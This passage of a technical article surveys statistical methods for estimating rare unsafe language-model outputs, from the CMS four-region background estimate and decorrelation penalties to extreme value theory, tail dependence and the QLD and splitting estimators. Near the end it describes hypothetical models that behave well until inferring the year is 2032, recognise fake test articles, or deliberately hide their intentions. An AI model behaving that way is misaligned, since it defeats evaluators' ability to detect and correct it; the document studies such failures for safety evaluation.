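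CMS tried the method on a search for top squarks. Collisions that produce them closely resemble those that produce pairs of top quarks. The training data contained about 100 million simulated background events and a million signal events. Using both penalties gave a smaller average prediction error than using either alone, and the highest sensitivity to the signal.

When the training penalties were too strong, events gathered in the four corners of the plot of one score against the other. The formula held and the distance correlation was almost zero, but the scores no longer separated signal from background. CMS also had a problem when it applied the distance-correlation penalty only to background events, as Kasieczka and colleagues had done. Very few background events then scored above 0.5 on either proxy, and among those that did, the two scores were clearly dependent. CMS avoided this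 by applying the penalty to signal events too. For an evaluator, independence among unsafe outputs would also help because the share of them that falls in A would then be the product of the two detection rates.

Choosing λ for each penalty took about 1,000 training runs. An alternative procedure let CMS set the permitted prediction error in advance, for example at about 10%, while training adjusted the penalty weights. This took about ten runs and gave more consistent results.

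CMS then used the original version on real collisions in *Search for top squarks in final states with many light-flavor jets* (2025). A could contain signal, so CMS checked the prediction in smaller four-region tables within the rest of the data. The errors there were similar to those in simulation. CMS assigned the background estimate an uncertainty of 3 to 15%, depending on the category of collision. For top squarks with masses between 300 and 450 GeV, the expected upper limit on the production rate was about half that of an earlier CMS search. In the running example, an uncertainty of 3 to 15% would be 6 to 30 outputs, compared with an excess of 60.

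Rare harms would make this training harder. CMS used batches of 4,096 events, half signal and half background. At the thresholds in the running example, an average of only 0.4 of the 2,048 harmless outputs in a batch that size would fall in region A, so the error term would be almost entirely noise. A batch would need 500,000 harmless outputs for about 100 to fall in A.

The evaluator would also need to know which training examples are harmless. Physicists get this information from simulation. Unlabeled chatbot traffic would not be a good substitute, even though nearly all of it is harmless, because 60 of the 260 outputs in A are unsafe in the running example. Training the scores on it until A × D equals B × C would make the excess disappear whether or not the model was safe. It would be better to train on traffic that people have already checked, perhaps from an older model, and then test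 whether the scores remain independent for the new one.

Even successful training may weaken the classifier, although CMS found only a small loss compared with a classifier trained without the penalties. Suppose the penalty lowers a harm classifier's detection rate from 80% to 60%, while the share of harmless outputs in each region stays the same. With 150 unsafe outputs per million and a prompt feature present in half of them, the expected excess falls from 60 to 45, or from 4.2 to 3.1 standard deviations above zero. The penalty would still be worthwhile if the original scores had a κ of 1.3, which alone produces a false excess of 60.

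### Adjusting a score after training

An evaluator can also leave the classifier as it is and change its scores afterwards. Vavřička, Sýkora and Schott (2025), in *A Numerical Rosenblatt Method for Forced Variable Independence*, replace each score with a rank among background events that have the same value of the other proxy. For language models, the new score would be:

γ(x, y) = share of harmless outputs with prompt feature x that score no higher than y

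If a reply to a prompt about poison scores higher than 99% of harmless replies to such prompts, its γ is 0.99. A reply to any other prompt is compared with harmless replies to those other prompts. In both groups, 1% of harmless outputs have a γ above 0.99, so the prompt feature no longer affects their chance of a high γ, and κ is 1. This is a version of a transformation that the statistician Murray Rosenblatt described in 1952.

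A continuous feature such as prompt length needs smoothing, because few prompts have exactly the same length. The paper uses two methods. One divides the data into bins with roughly equal numbers of events, and the other gives more weight to events with similar values. On artificial data with 100,000 background events as the reference sample, both methods reduced the distance correlation from about 0.3 to about 0.0002.

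Vavřička and colleagues also compared their method with DisCo on simulated collisions. They trained 210 DisCo networks with different penalties, and many were no better than chance at recognising the signal. Only one matched the new method's low distance correlation and remained useful as a classifier. The new method's transformed scores kept almost all of the original classifier's accuracy. CMS had much better results with a penalty of this kind, but it had far more training data than the 45,000 events of each class used to train the DisCo networks in this comparison.

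The paper reports errors of only a few parts per million when the four-region formula estimates the signal, but these are for the best of 10,000 pairs of thresholds, which the researchers chose using the correct answer. Even the original, dependent classifier had an error of about six parts per million at its best thresholds. The transformed scores also gave small errors over a much wider range of thresholds, which is more useful because an evaluator wouldn't know in advance which pair was best.

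The method assumes that the reference sample contains no signal, and Vavřička and colleagues did not test what happens when it does. For an evaluator, signal in the reference sample could remove the whole excess. Suppose the outputs in the running example serve as their own reference sample. Of the 20,060 with the prompt feature, exactly 1%, or about 201, will rank in the top 1%, however many are unsafe. The formula will also predict about 201, so the excess will be zero.

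A clean reference sample would have to be large. The evaluator would need about 40,000 harmless outputs with the feature to set the 1% threshold for those prompts so that the true share of harmless outputs above it has a relative error of about 5%. If 2% of harmless outputs have the feature, the evaluator would have to collect about two million harmless outputs in total. With such a sample, the evaluator could predict the harmless count in A directly, as 1% of the outputs with the feature. The four regions would still be useful if false alarms later became more common, provided they increased by the same factor for both kinds of prompt.

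### Modelling hidden groups

Stratification requires a topic label for each output. A mixture model can instead estimate the groups from the data. It treats each output as a member of one of several unseen classes, such as ordinary, sensitive but harmless, and unsafe. Each class k has a share π_k of the outputs and its own distribution for each measure. If the measures are independent within every class, the probability of a particular set of measurements x₁, x₂ and so on is:

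P(x) = Σ_k π_k × P(x₁ | k) × P(x₂ | k) × …

The fit estimates the shares and the distributions together. It gives each output a probability of belonging to each class, so an output just below a threshold still contributes to the estimate. The paper on Bayesian inference shows that the four-region formula is a special case, with two classes, two yes-or-no measures and no signal outside A.

Two yes-or-no proxies are not enough to fit three classes. Their four counts provide three free values, but the model has eight unknowns (two rates for each class and two class shares). Six yes-or-no measures would provide 63 free values for 20 unknowns. An evaluator could add other classifier scores, prompt length and perhaps the number of times the user rephrased a request. These measures would have to be independent within each class, which would be hard to justify if several classifiers make the same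 mistakes.

*Improvement and generalization of ABCD method with Bayesian inference* tests the approach on synthetic data resembling collisions that produce pairs of Higgs bosons. Each dataset had 20,000 events, two kinds of background, six measures and a signal share of 1% or 0.5%. Over 25 datasets for each share, the mixture model estimated the signal more accurately than the four-region formula. With a strict threshold, the formula gave a good estimate for region A but missed much of the signal elsewhere. A looser threshold captured more signal but made the estimate for A less accurate.

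The comparison favoured the mixture model because the researchers generated the data from the same types of distribution that they later fitted. The mixture model also used six separate measures, which the four-region formula had to combine into two. Real classifier scores won't follow a known distribution so closely. At an unsafe-output rate of ten per million, a tiny error in the shape of the harmless classes could add more false unsafe outputs to the estimate than there are real ones. The smallest nonzero signal in the test was 500 times as common.

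### Limits without independence

The share of outputs that are high on both proxies has limits even if nothing is known about the dependence. Let p be the share of harmless outputs with a high score and q the share with the prompt feature. Then:

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ share with both ≤ min(p, q)

These are the Fréchet limits. The share of outputs with both properties can't exceed the share with the rarer one, and if p and q add up to more than 100%, some outputs must have both. Applying these limits to detection rates of 80% and 50% gave the earlier limits of 30% and 50% on the share of unsafe outputs in A.

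The limits are much less useful for harmless outputs because both properties are rare. With p at 1% and q at 2%, anywhere from 0 to 10,000 of a million harmless outputs could fall in A. The evaluator found 260 outputs there in total, so the limits allow all of them to be harmless or all to be unsafe.

A narrower range requires some judgement about κ. The evaluator can calculate the excess for each plausible value:

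excess in A = 260 − κ × 200

| κ among harmless outputs | Predicted harmless outputs in A | Excess | 95% interval from sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 180 | 80 | 48 to 112 |
| 1.0 | 200 | 60 | 28 to 92 |
| 1.1 | 220 | 40 | 8 to 72 |
| 1.2 | 240 | 20 | −12 to 52 |
| 1.3 | 260 | 0 | −32 to 32 |

If κ could be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.3, the excess is between 0 and 80 per million, before allowing for sampling error. If 40% of unsafe outputs fall in A, the total rate is between 0 and 200 per million. More traffic would reduce the sampling error relative to the excess, but it would not narrow the range due to κ.

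The evaluator can also report the value of κ at which the excess disappears, which is 260/200 = 1.3. For readers who think the dependence is stronger than that, the result is not evidence of harm. The excess is at least two standard deviations above zero only if κ is below about 1.14.

The plausible range for κ should come from evidence, such as its values within separate topics, in neighbouring score bands or among labelled harmless outputs. If that evidence gives a κ of 1.1 with a standard error of 0.1, the excess is 40 ± 26. The range from 0.9 to 1.3 is an illustration, and the range for a language model could be much wider. Hu and colleagues' counts gave values of 5.5 or more, although those counts mixed harmful and harmless replies.

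Sometimes the direction of the dependence is easier to justify than its size. If the proxies are independent within each topic, and topics with more false alarms also have more prompts with the feature, then κ is at least 1 and the excess in A is at most 60, or 92 at the upper end of the 95% interval. This upper limit fails if refusals push κ below 1, and it can also be too low if B or C contains many unsafe outputs.

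## Extrapolating to scores beyond the data

The estimates so far have used thresholds that thousands of outputs exceed. An evaluator may be more concerned about outputs more extreme than any in the sample, such as replies with a higher harm score than the classifier has yet given. If no output reaches the score threshold, regions A and B are both empty, and the formula predicts zero whatever the true rate is. The evaluator then has to use less extreme outputs to estimate how quickly high scores become rare and how the dependence between the proxies changes as scores rise.

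### The tail of one score

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. One of its main results concerns the outputs whose score S exceeds a high threshold u. For many kinds of score, the amounts by which they exceed u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

Pr(S > u + y, given S > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape parameter ξ sets how quickly large excesses become rare. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), an exponential tail. When ξ is positive, the tail is heavier, so very high scores are more common. When ξ is negative, no score can exceed u + σ/|ξ|.

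Small differences in ξ matter a great deal far from the data. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 outputs exceed u and that σ is 1. The evaluator wants to know how many outputs exceed u + 10:

| Shape ξ | Outputs above u + 10, per million |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 9.8 |
| 0.2 | 41 |

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, gives the standard error of the usual estimate of ξ as about (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of outputs above u. With 100 such outputs and a true ξ of zero, the standard error is 0.1, so an evaluator could easily get any of the values in the table. A real fit also estimates σ, and the errors in the two estimates partly cancel, but the uncertainty remains large. Reducing the standard error of ξ to 0.01 would require 10,000 outputs above u, or a million outputs in total. Lowering u would also put more outputs above it, but the generalised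 Pareto formula is only accurate for high thresholds.

### Forecasting the riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues applied extreme value theory to the elicitation probability, the chance that a particular prompt produces the unsafe behaviour. This probability is informative even when every reply in the evaluation was safe, because some prompts come closer to causing a failure than others. Jones and colleagues converted each probability p into a score:

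ψ = −log(−log p)

They assumed that the share of prompts above a given score has an exponential tail, so its logarithm falls in a straight line:

log Pr(score > ψ) = aψ + b

This is a generalised Pareto tail with ξ fixed at zero. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set and extended it to estimate the highest score in a larger set.

On this scale, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies log p by the same factor. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁹, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁶. The magnitude of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 9 to 6. If the pattern continues, it will be 4 for one prompt in 10,000 and about 2.7 for one in 100,000. The riskiest prompt in a deployment of 100,000 would have about a 0.2% chance of producing the unsafe behaviour.

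To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They measured elicitation probabilities for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

The results were weaker across all the evaluation set sizes tested, which included sets of only 100 prompts. Overall, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The other 28% must therefore have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with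 34% for the tail method.

The highest elicitation probability differs from the unsafe-output rate, which averages over all prompts. Jones and colleagues also forecast a quantity closer to that rate, the chance of at least one harmful reply if the model answers every prompt once. Their forecasts used 1,000 prompts to predict results for up to 500,000, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or about a factor of 20.

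Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, although a model can give the same information in many ways. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) attributes this choice to the computation needed to sample enough replies. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 replies to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained a key term. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the probabilities were higher than in the other tests and the forecasts covered at most 10,000 prompts.

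The method also requires the evaluation prompts to come from the same distribution as the deployment prompts and to include the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested it on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050, and the forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

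Schwarzer and Niekum identify three sources of error. Random variation in the ten highest scores tends to make the forecast too high, which may explain why Jones and colleagues had more overestimates than underestimates. A tail that is not exponential can push the forecast in either direction. The forecast is too low if the evaluation set contains no examples of a rare kind of dangerous prompt. In one of their experiments, optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts, so a set of 44 prompts usually had none, while a set of 891 usually had at least one. If the scores of common prompts are unrelated to the scores of such attacks, no method that looks only at common prompts can predict the attacks' effect. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore fine-tuned the model itself to make its worst scores easier to forecast. This reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 in that experiment and about 3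 on the toxic prompts.

### Testing claims about the shape of the tail

Jones and colleagues fixed ξ in advance, whereas Zhou tried to estimate it and asked whether it could distinguish two models with similar average toxicity. Zhou used four open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Each model completed 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard dataset, and Detoxify, an open classifier, scored the replies.

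Before the main runs, Zhou set five conditions, or gates, that a comparison between two models had to meet:

| Gate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1. Similar means | The 95% interval for the difference in mean score lies within ±0.10 |
| 2. Similar worst cases | The 95% interval for the difference in the average of the worst tenth lies within ±0.20 |
| 3. Enough data | Each model has at least 500 replies above the threshold |
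| 4. Good fit | A statistical test does not reject the generalised Pareto distribution |
| 5. Stability | ξ changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves by two percentile points |

The two estimates of ξ also had to differ by more than 0.10 and have 95% intervals that did not overlap to count as different. Zhou calculated that detecting a difference of 0.10 with 80% probability would need at least 1,570 replies above the threshold for each model. With the threshold at the 95th percentile, that requires about 31,400 prompts, so the main runs used 30,000.

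Each of the last three gates caught a false positive. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou added random noise to one model's internal representation of the input, and the estimate of ξ rose from 0.69 to 0.97. Both fits passed the goodness-of-fit test, but each used only 100 replies, too few for gate 3. With 30,000 prompts, the two estimates were nearly equal, at 0.907 and 0.916.

The second false positive came from the scale of the scores. Detoxify gives a probability between 0 and 1, and the scores of very toxic replies cluster just below 1. Fits to these probabilities gave ξ between 0.9 and 1.2, which would mean extremely heavy tails, but three of the four models failed gate 4. Zhou then converted each probability s to log-odds, log(s/(1 − s)), which have no upper limit. At the 99th percentile, all four models passed the test and ξ was between −0.18 and 0. An evaluator who fits a tail to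 a harm classifier's output should probably make the same conversion.

The third depended on the threshold. At the 97th percentile, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B met every requirement except stability, with estimates 0.139 apart. No pair did so at the other four thresholds, and Qwen's estimate moved by more than 0.05 when the threshold changed.

After applying all the gates, Zhou rejected the claim that ξ distinguishes these models. This result is tentative because only one pair had similar enough means and worst cases to compare. The two models' estimates of ξ differed by 0.095, just under the minimum of 0.10. Zhou chose the 99th percentile for this comparison after seeing the data. The top 1% of 30,000 replies is only 300, which is fewer than gate 3 requires and gives the difference a standard error of about 0.08. The true difference could be zero or well above 0.10, so Zhou describes the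 result as a failure to detect a difference.

Zhou tried a second score, which measured how improbable each reply was under another language model. The generalised Pareto distribution failed the goodness-of-fit test for every model, so the claim did not hold there either. The highest scores came from unusual text such as code and website boilerplate, and a single distribution did not fit this mixture.

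These results are compatible with the forecasts by Jones and colleagues because the two studies fitted different quantities. Zhou estimated ξ from the toxicity of individual replies. Jones and colleagues assumed that ξ was zero for a transformed probability and used the tail to forecast its highest value. Zhou's estimates on the log-odds scale were also close to zero, but they are weak evidence about a different score. Ten scores are too few to test whether ξ is zero, which is a more serious problem for the forecasts. The standard error of ξ would be about 0.3, so an evaluator could not distinguish an exponential tail from one heavy enough to make the forecast far too low.

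### How dependence changes at extreme scores

The four-region estimate requires more than a good model of one score's tail, because κ can also change as the thresholds rise. In the running example, the prompt feature is either present or absent, so only the output score has a tail. Suppose that 1% of harmless outputs exceed the score threshold u whether or not the prompt has the feature, so κ is 1. Suppose also that both groups have exponential tails, with σ equal to 1.1 for prompts with the feature and 1 for the rest. If the threshold rises to u + 10, harmless outputs from prompts with the feature exceed it about 2.5 times as often as the others, so κ is about 2.5. The evaluator would probably not notice the difference in σ, because only 200 harmless outputs from prompts with the feature are above u, which gives the estimate of σ a standard error of 7% even if ξ is known to be zero.

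If both proxies are continuous, such as the scores of two classifiers, both can become extreme. Let t be the share of outputs above the threshold on each score. The tail dependence coefficient χ starts from the chance that an output above one threshold is also above the other:

χ(t) = Pr(both scores above their thresholds) / t

The coefficient is the limit of χ(t) as t approaches zero. It is 1 if the two scores always rank outputs in the same order, and 0 if they are independent, because χ(t) then equals t.

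Many dependent scores also have a χ of zero. Kiriliouk, Segers and Warchoł (2014) note in *Nonparametric estimation of extremal dependence* that this includes every pair of normally distributed variables with a correlation below 1. As the thresholds rise, an output that is extreme on one score becomes less and less likely to be extreme on the other, which statisticians call asymptotic independence. But joint extremes can still be far more likely than under true independence, and Kiriliouk and colleagues call it inadequate to treat asymptotic independence as true independence.

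The Ledford-Tawn coefficient η describes how fast the joint probability falls:

Pr(both scores above their thresholds) ≈ L × t^(1/η)

Here L changes slowly with t. The joint probability is t² under independence, so η is 1/2, and t under full dependence, so η is 1. If η is below 1, χ must be zero. *Tail dependence of the Gaussian copula revisited* (Furman, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2016) gives the exponent 1/η as 2/(1 + ρ) for normal variables with a positive correlation ρ.

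An evaluator can estimate η with the same tools as for a single score. For each output, let t₁ and t₂ be the shares of outputs that score at least as high on the first and second scores, and let T be the smaller of 1/t₁ and 1/t₂. An output is in the top 1% on both scores only if T is at least 100. *A modeler's guide to extreme value software* (2022) explains that η is the shape parameter of a generalised Pareto distribution fitted to the high values of T. With 100 such values and a true η of 0.75, the standard error is about 0.075, and the 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 0.9. If the evaluator raises both thresholds so that outputs exceed each one a hundred times less often, the probability of exceeding both could fall by a factor of about 170 to 2,200.

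Both coefficients describe equally rare thresholds, but an evaluator's thresholds may not be equally rare. Furman and colleagues give an example with χ = 0.25 in which making one threshold twice as rare and the other half as rare doubles the joint probability. If the scores were independent, the joint probability would not change. They prove that this increase can't happen with positively correlated normal variables, for which equally rare thresholds give the highest joint probability.

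### Thresholds that one output in 10,000 exceeds

Suppose that each score exceeds its threshold with probability t = 10⁻⁴. The probability that both exceed their thresholds is 10⁻⁸ under independence and 10⁻⁴ under full dependence. For normal variables with a correlation of 0.5, the exponent 1/η is 4/3, so t^(1/η) is 4.6 × 10⁻⁶. This leaves out L, and numerical integration gives about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶. In a billion outputs, the expected number for which both scores exceed their thresholds is 10 under independence, about 2,300 with the normal variables and 100,000 under full dependence.

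Moderate scores may not be enough to tell which of these figures is closest to the truth. The table below adds two other forms of dependence. One is the Frank copula, which *Self-thresholding angular-radial models of extremal dependence* (2026) describes as associated in the body of the data but independent in the tail. The other is the logistic model, one of Kiriliouk and colleagues' examples, which has a positive χ. The strength of each is set so that it gives the same number of joint cases as the normal variables when both thresholds are at the top 10%.

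| Share above each threshold | Independent | Frank | Normal, ρ = 0.5 | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 32,400 | 32,400 | 32,400 |
| 1% | 100 | 450 | 1,290 | 2,650 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 4.7 | 54 | 260 |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.047 | 2.3 | 26 |

*Expected joint cases per million outputs*

At the top 10%, κ is 5.9 for all three dependent pairs. At the top 0.01%, κ is 4.7 for Frank, about 240 for the normal variables and about 4,700 for the logistic model. The normal variables are asymptotically independent, yet their κ keeps rising because the joint probability falls more slowly than t². An evaluator who measured κ at the top 10% and used it at the top 0.01% would predict 0.059 joint cases per million. This prediction is about a quarter too high for Frank, but 40 times too low for the normal variables and 440 times too low for the logistic model.

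Measuring κ at several thresholds helps. With a million outputs, the joint counts at the top 1% differ enough to tell the three apart. For the normal variables, κ rises from 5.9 at the top 10% to 17 at the top 1%. If the evaluator assumed κ would grow by the same factor with each further tenfold step, the prediction at the top 0.01% would be 135. The true value is 240, so the prediction is still too low, but by less than a factor of two.

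A trend in κ can also stop holding beyond the data, for the same reason that forecasts of the riskiest prompts can fail. Suppose the two scores behave like the normal variables, except that one harmless output in 100,000 belongs to an unusual group that scores extremely high on both. In a million outputs, this group adds 10 joint cases to the 1,290 at the top 1%, which is well within the random variation of about 36. At the original thresholds for the top 0.01%, it raises the number of joint cases from 2.3 to about 12 per million.

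## Independence tested inside language models

Wu and Hilton tested an independence assumption on language-model outputs as rare as one in a billion. Their models were small enough to run about four billion times, so they could measure each output's true probability and compare it with their estimates. Their method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits a model's internal state into two parts and treats them as independent, much as the four-region estimate treats two proxies.

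### One target token

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next. Wu and Hilton picked a target token and estimated how often it would have the highest logit.

Wu and Hilton used three transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, with one, two and four layers. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as random English words, hexadecimal characters and fragments of Python code. They drew the tokens of each input independently, so most inputs were nonsense. For each model and distribution, they ran 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs and chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run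 the model only about 65,000 times. With so few runs, random sampling would rarely produce a target token.

### Splitting and recombining

Just before it calculates the logits, each of these models represents the input as a list of 512 numbers, called an activation. The activation determines which token wins. QLD has five steps:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the activations.
2. Transform the activations so that the 512 numbers have equal variance and no correlation with each other, which is called whitening.
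3. Find the shortest whitened activation that makes the target token win, and call its direction d.
4. Split each whitened activation into a part along d, called a, and a remainder, called b.
5. Combine every a with every b, including those from different inputs, and count how often the target token wins.

The estimate is the share of winning combinations:

(number of pairs i, j for which aᵢ + bⱼ makes the target token win) / n²

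In an invented example where b is a single number, four inputs give the values (a, b) = (5, 0), (−5, 0), (0, 5) and (0, −5), and the target token wins if a + b is more than 8. None of the four inputs has a sum above 8, so random sampling estimates the probability as zero. Pairing each a with each b gives 16 combinations. Only one has a sum above 8, with a = 5 from the first input and b = 5 from the third, so QLD estimates the probability as 1/16.

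A program can count the pairs that make the target token win without checking every pair. For any given b, the values of a that make the target token win form a single interval, so the program sorts the values of a once and then looks up how many fall in the interval for each b.

QLD is closely related to the four-region estimate. Suppose the target token won whenever a and b each exceeded a threshold. The number of winning pairs would be the number of inputs with a high a times the number with a high b, and dividing by n² would give p × q. This calculation gave 0.1 per million for detailed toxin instructions to a user with a grudge. QLD does the same without thresholds, so a very high a can make up for a moderate b. Like that calculation, QLD requires a and b to be independent across all inputs, not only among harmless ones.

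Recombination can reach probabilities far below 1/n because 65,536 inputs give 4.3 billion pairs. The gain depends on how evenly the two parts contribute. By Wu and Hilton's formulas for two normally distributed parts, estimating a one-in-a-billion probability takes roughly 32,000 inputs if both parts matter equally and 100,000 if b matters twice as much as a. If only a matters, it takes a billion, no better than random sampling. Since b has 511 dimensions and a has one, most directions would give b nearly all the influence, so Wu and Hilton chose d to make a's share as large as they could.

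The same limit applies to proxies. An evaluator can estimate a one-in-a-billion combination from a modest sample if each feature occurs once in 32,000 outputs, but not if one feature occurs once in 10 outputs and the other once in 100 million.

### Results against sampling

Wu and Hilton compared QLD with a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit. In the recorded talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) explains that QLD grew out of attempts to model the logits as normal, which failed in the tails. Wu and Hilton also tried two kinds of importance sampling, which draws inputs that favour the target token and reweights the results. One adjusts the probability of each input token separately, while the other takes a random walk through whole inputs.

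Wu and Hilton reported the average squared error in the logarithm of the probability. The table converts this into the typical factor by which each method's estimate differed from the true probability.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Normal fit | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| QLD | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 4 | 6 | 7 |
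| Importance sampling, random walk | 6 | 6 | 5 |

The constant guess is used in place of random sampling, which would return zero for almost every target. QLD beat the constant guess, but importance sampling did better for every model size. The order is the same on Wu and Hilton's main score, the Itakura–Saito loss, where lower is better. For the four-layer model, the loss is 2.62 for the constant guess, 2.16 for QLD and 1.48 for the random walk. QLD had the best score in only one of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, the one-layer model with Spanish text.

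When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more inputs, it improved and then levelled off, still less accurate than importance sampling. They attribute the remaining error to the independence assumption.

These figures make all the methods look more accurate than they would be in practice, because Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates before scoring them. Many estimates were zero, which would have made the error infinite, so they converted each estimate x to a·xᶜ + b, choosing the three constants to fit the known probabilities of other target tokens. This replaces zeros with a small nonzero number and can also remove a consistent overestimate. Someone evaluating a real model wouldn't know the true probabilities and so couldn't make this adjustment.

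### Scoring without the correction

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without the adjustment. They also corrected an error in the public QLD code, which improved its results. Their scoring rule, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, stays finite when an estimate is zero. For a true probability r and an estimate e, it is:

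loss = r^(α−2) × ∫ (t − r)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from r to e

The factor in front gives the same relative error about the same loss for rare and very rare events. The small number ε keeps the loss finite at zero, and α sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. At α = 1.5, a tenfold error in either direction gives a loss of about 3. At α = 2, the loss is 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate and 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate. With ε at zero, α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss.

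The table shows the average losses at α = 1.5. It includes Parulekar and Liu's own method, a form of splitting.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| Splitting | 17 | 51 | 28 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 456 | 453 | 380 |

QLD now scores better than importance sampling, mainly because importance sampling often found no input that produced the target token and returned zero. With the value of ε used here, the penalty for a zero is about 330 when the true probability is one in ten million. A smaller penalty would narrow the gap, so this reversal depends partly on the scoring rule. Still, an evaluator who gets a zero from importance sampling has learned little more than they would have from random sampling.

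Without the correction, QLD's estimates were poor, with an average loss of 47. A single overestimate by a factor of about 650 would produce the same loss. Parulekar and Liu found that QLD usually overestimated, and that the overestimates grew as the target tokens became rarer.

They trace this to whitening, which removes correlation but guarantees independence only in special cases, such as when the activations are jointly normal. Language model activations have heavy tails and a few extreme dimensions. The four invented inputs above show how an overestimate can arise. Across them, a and b are uncorrelated, but whenever one is far from zero, the other is exactly zero. If all inputs followed this pattern, a + b would never exceed 5, so the true probability would be zero, but QLD would still give 1/16.

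In four-region terms, such an overestimate corresponds to a κ below 1. Shared topics tend to have the opposite effect, so an evaluator can't infer from QLD's results whether an estimate from real traffic will be too high or too low.

### Splitting a rare event into steps

Parulekar and Liu's method expresses one tiny probability as a product of larger ones, without recombining parts of different activations. An activation's score is the target token's logit minus the highest other logit, so the target token has the highest logit when the score reaches zero. The method starts with 2,000 activations and keeps the 40% with the highest scores, which sets the first cutoff. It copies these until there are 2,000 again, then moves the copies at random without letting any score fall below the current cutoff. Each round raises the cutoff until it reaches zero. The estimate is the product of the shares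 kept in each round. At 40% a round, a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 rounds.

The random moves follow a distribution that Parulekar and Liu fitted to ordinary activations. It has heavy tails but brings back an independence assumption, this time among the 512 whitened numbers. They tested how much the distribution's shape matters on 12 target tokens that followed hexadecimal text. With the tails of a normal distribution, 92% of the estimates were too low by a factor of at least 1,000. With the heavier tails they usually used, this happened for one of the 12 tokens. A distribution that let the numbers become extreme together avoided that error too, but one token is weak evidence.

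Splitting was less biased than QLD, but its errors varied more from token to token. Depending on the model and distribution, the standard deviation of these errors was a factor of 5 to about 1,300, compared with 4 to 63 for QLD. Five runs on the same token gave almost the same answer, so repeating the estimate would not have revealed the errors. Splitting also took 300 to 400 times as long as QLD.

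The best method depends on which errors matter. At α = 2, QLD beat splitting by 857 to 4,547 on the four-layer model, because QLD's errors were mostly overestimates, which are penalized less. Splitting's advantage at α = 1.5 came mainly from the rarest tokens, whose true probabilities are uncertain. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured probability has a relative standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu left out the tokens that appeared least often, splitting no longer beat QLD for every model size.

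### Estimates that need no bad input

Wu and Hilton developed QLD at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies the theory of AI alignment. ARC still favours such methods because importance sampling has to find an input that triggers the rare event. Wu and Hilton call QLD "non-constructive" because it can give a positive estimate without finding such an input.

The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* illustrates the difference with SHA-256, a function that turns any input into a 256-bit string. Finding an input that produces a particular string is infeasible. But the strings look random, so it is easy to estimate the probability of any one string as about 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

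Hilton gives an example closer to AI safety, in which a model behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Testers could write fake newspaper articles from 2032, but a capable model might detect inconsistencies and recognise the test. Under ARC's approach, the testers would randomise details they can't predict, such as the president's name. An algorithm might find that three neurons each check one detail and that the model misbehaves when all three are active. It could estimate the chance that all three are active without anyone writing a convincing article.

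To get that chance, the algorithm would have to multiply probabilities, as the four-region estimate does. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of a catastrophe that requires 20 features to be active at once, each of which is active on one input in 100. If the features were independent, the probability would be 10⁻⁴⁰. But if one input in 10,000 had a property that activated all 20, the probability would be at least 10⁻⁴, and each feature could still be active on one input in 100.

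ARC replies that the estimates don't have to be precise. A model that deliberately hides its intentions should cause catastrophes far more often than a harmless one does by accident, so a rough estimate might be enough to tell them apart. Developers could also train a model to lower the estimate. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding bad inputs and training on them, which developers already do. Training against an estimate based on activations might also reduce failures that nobody has found.

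### Doubts and the state of the theory

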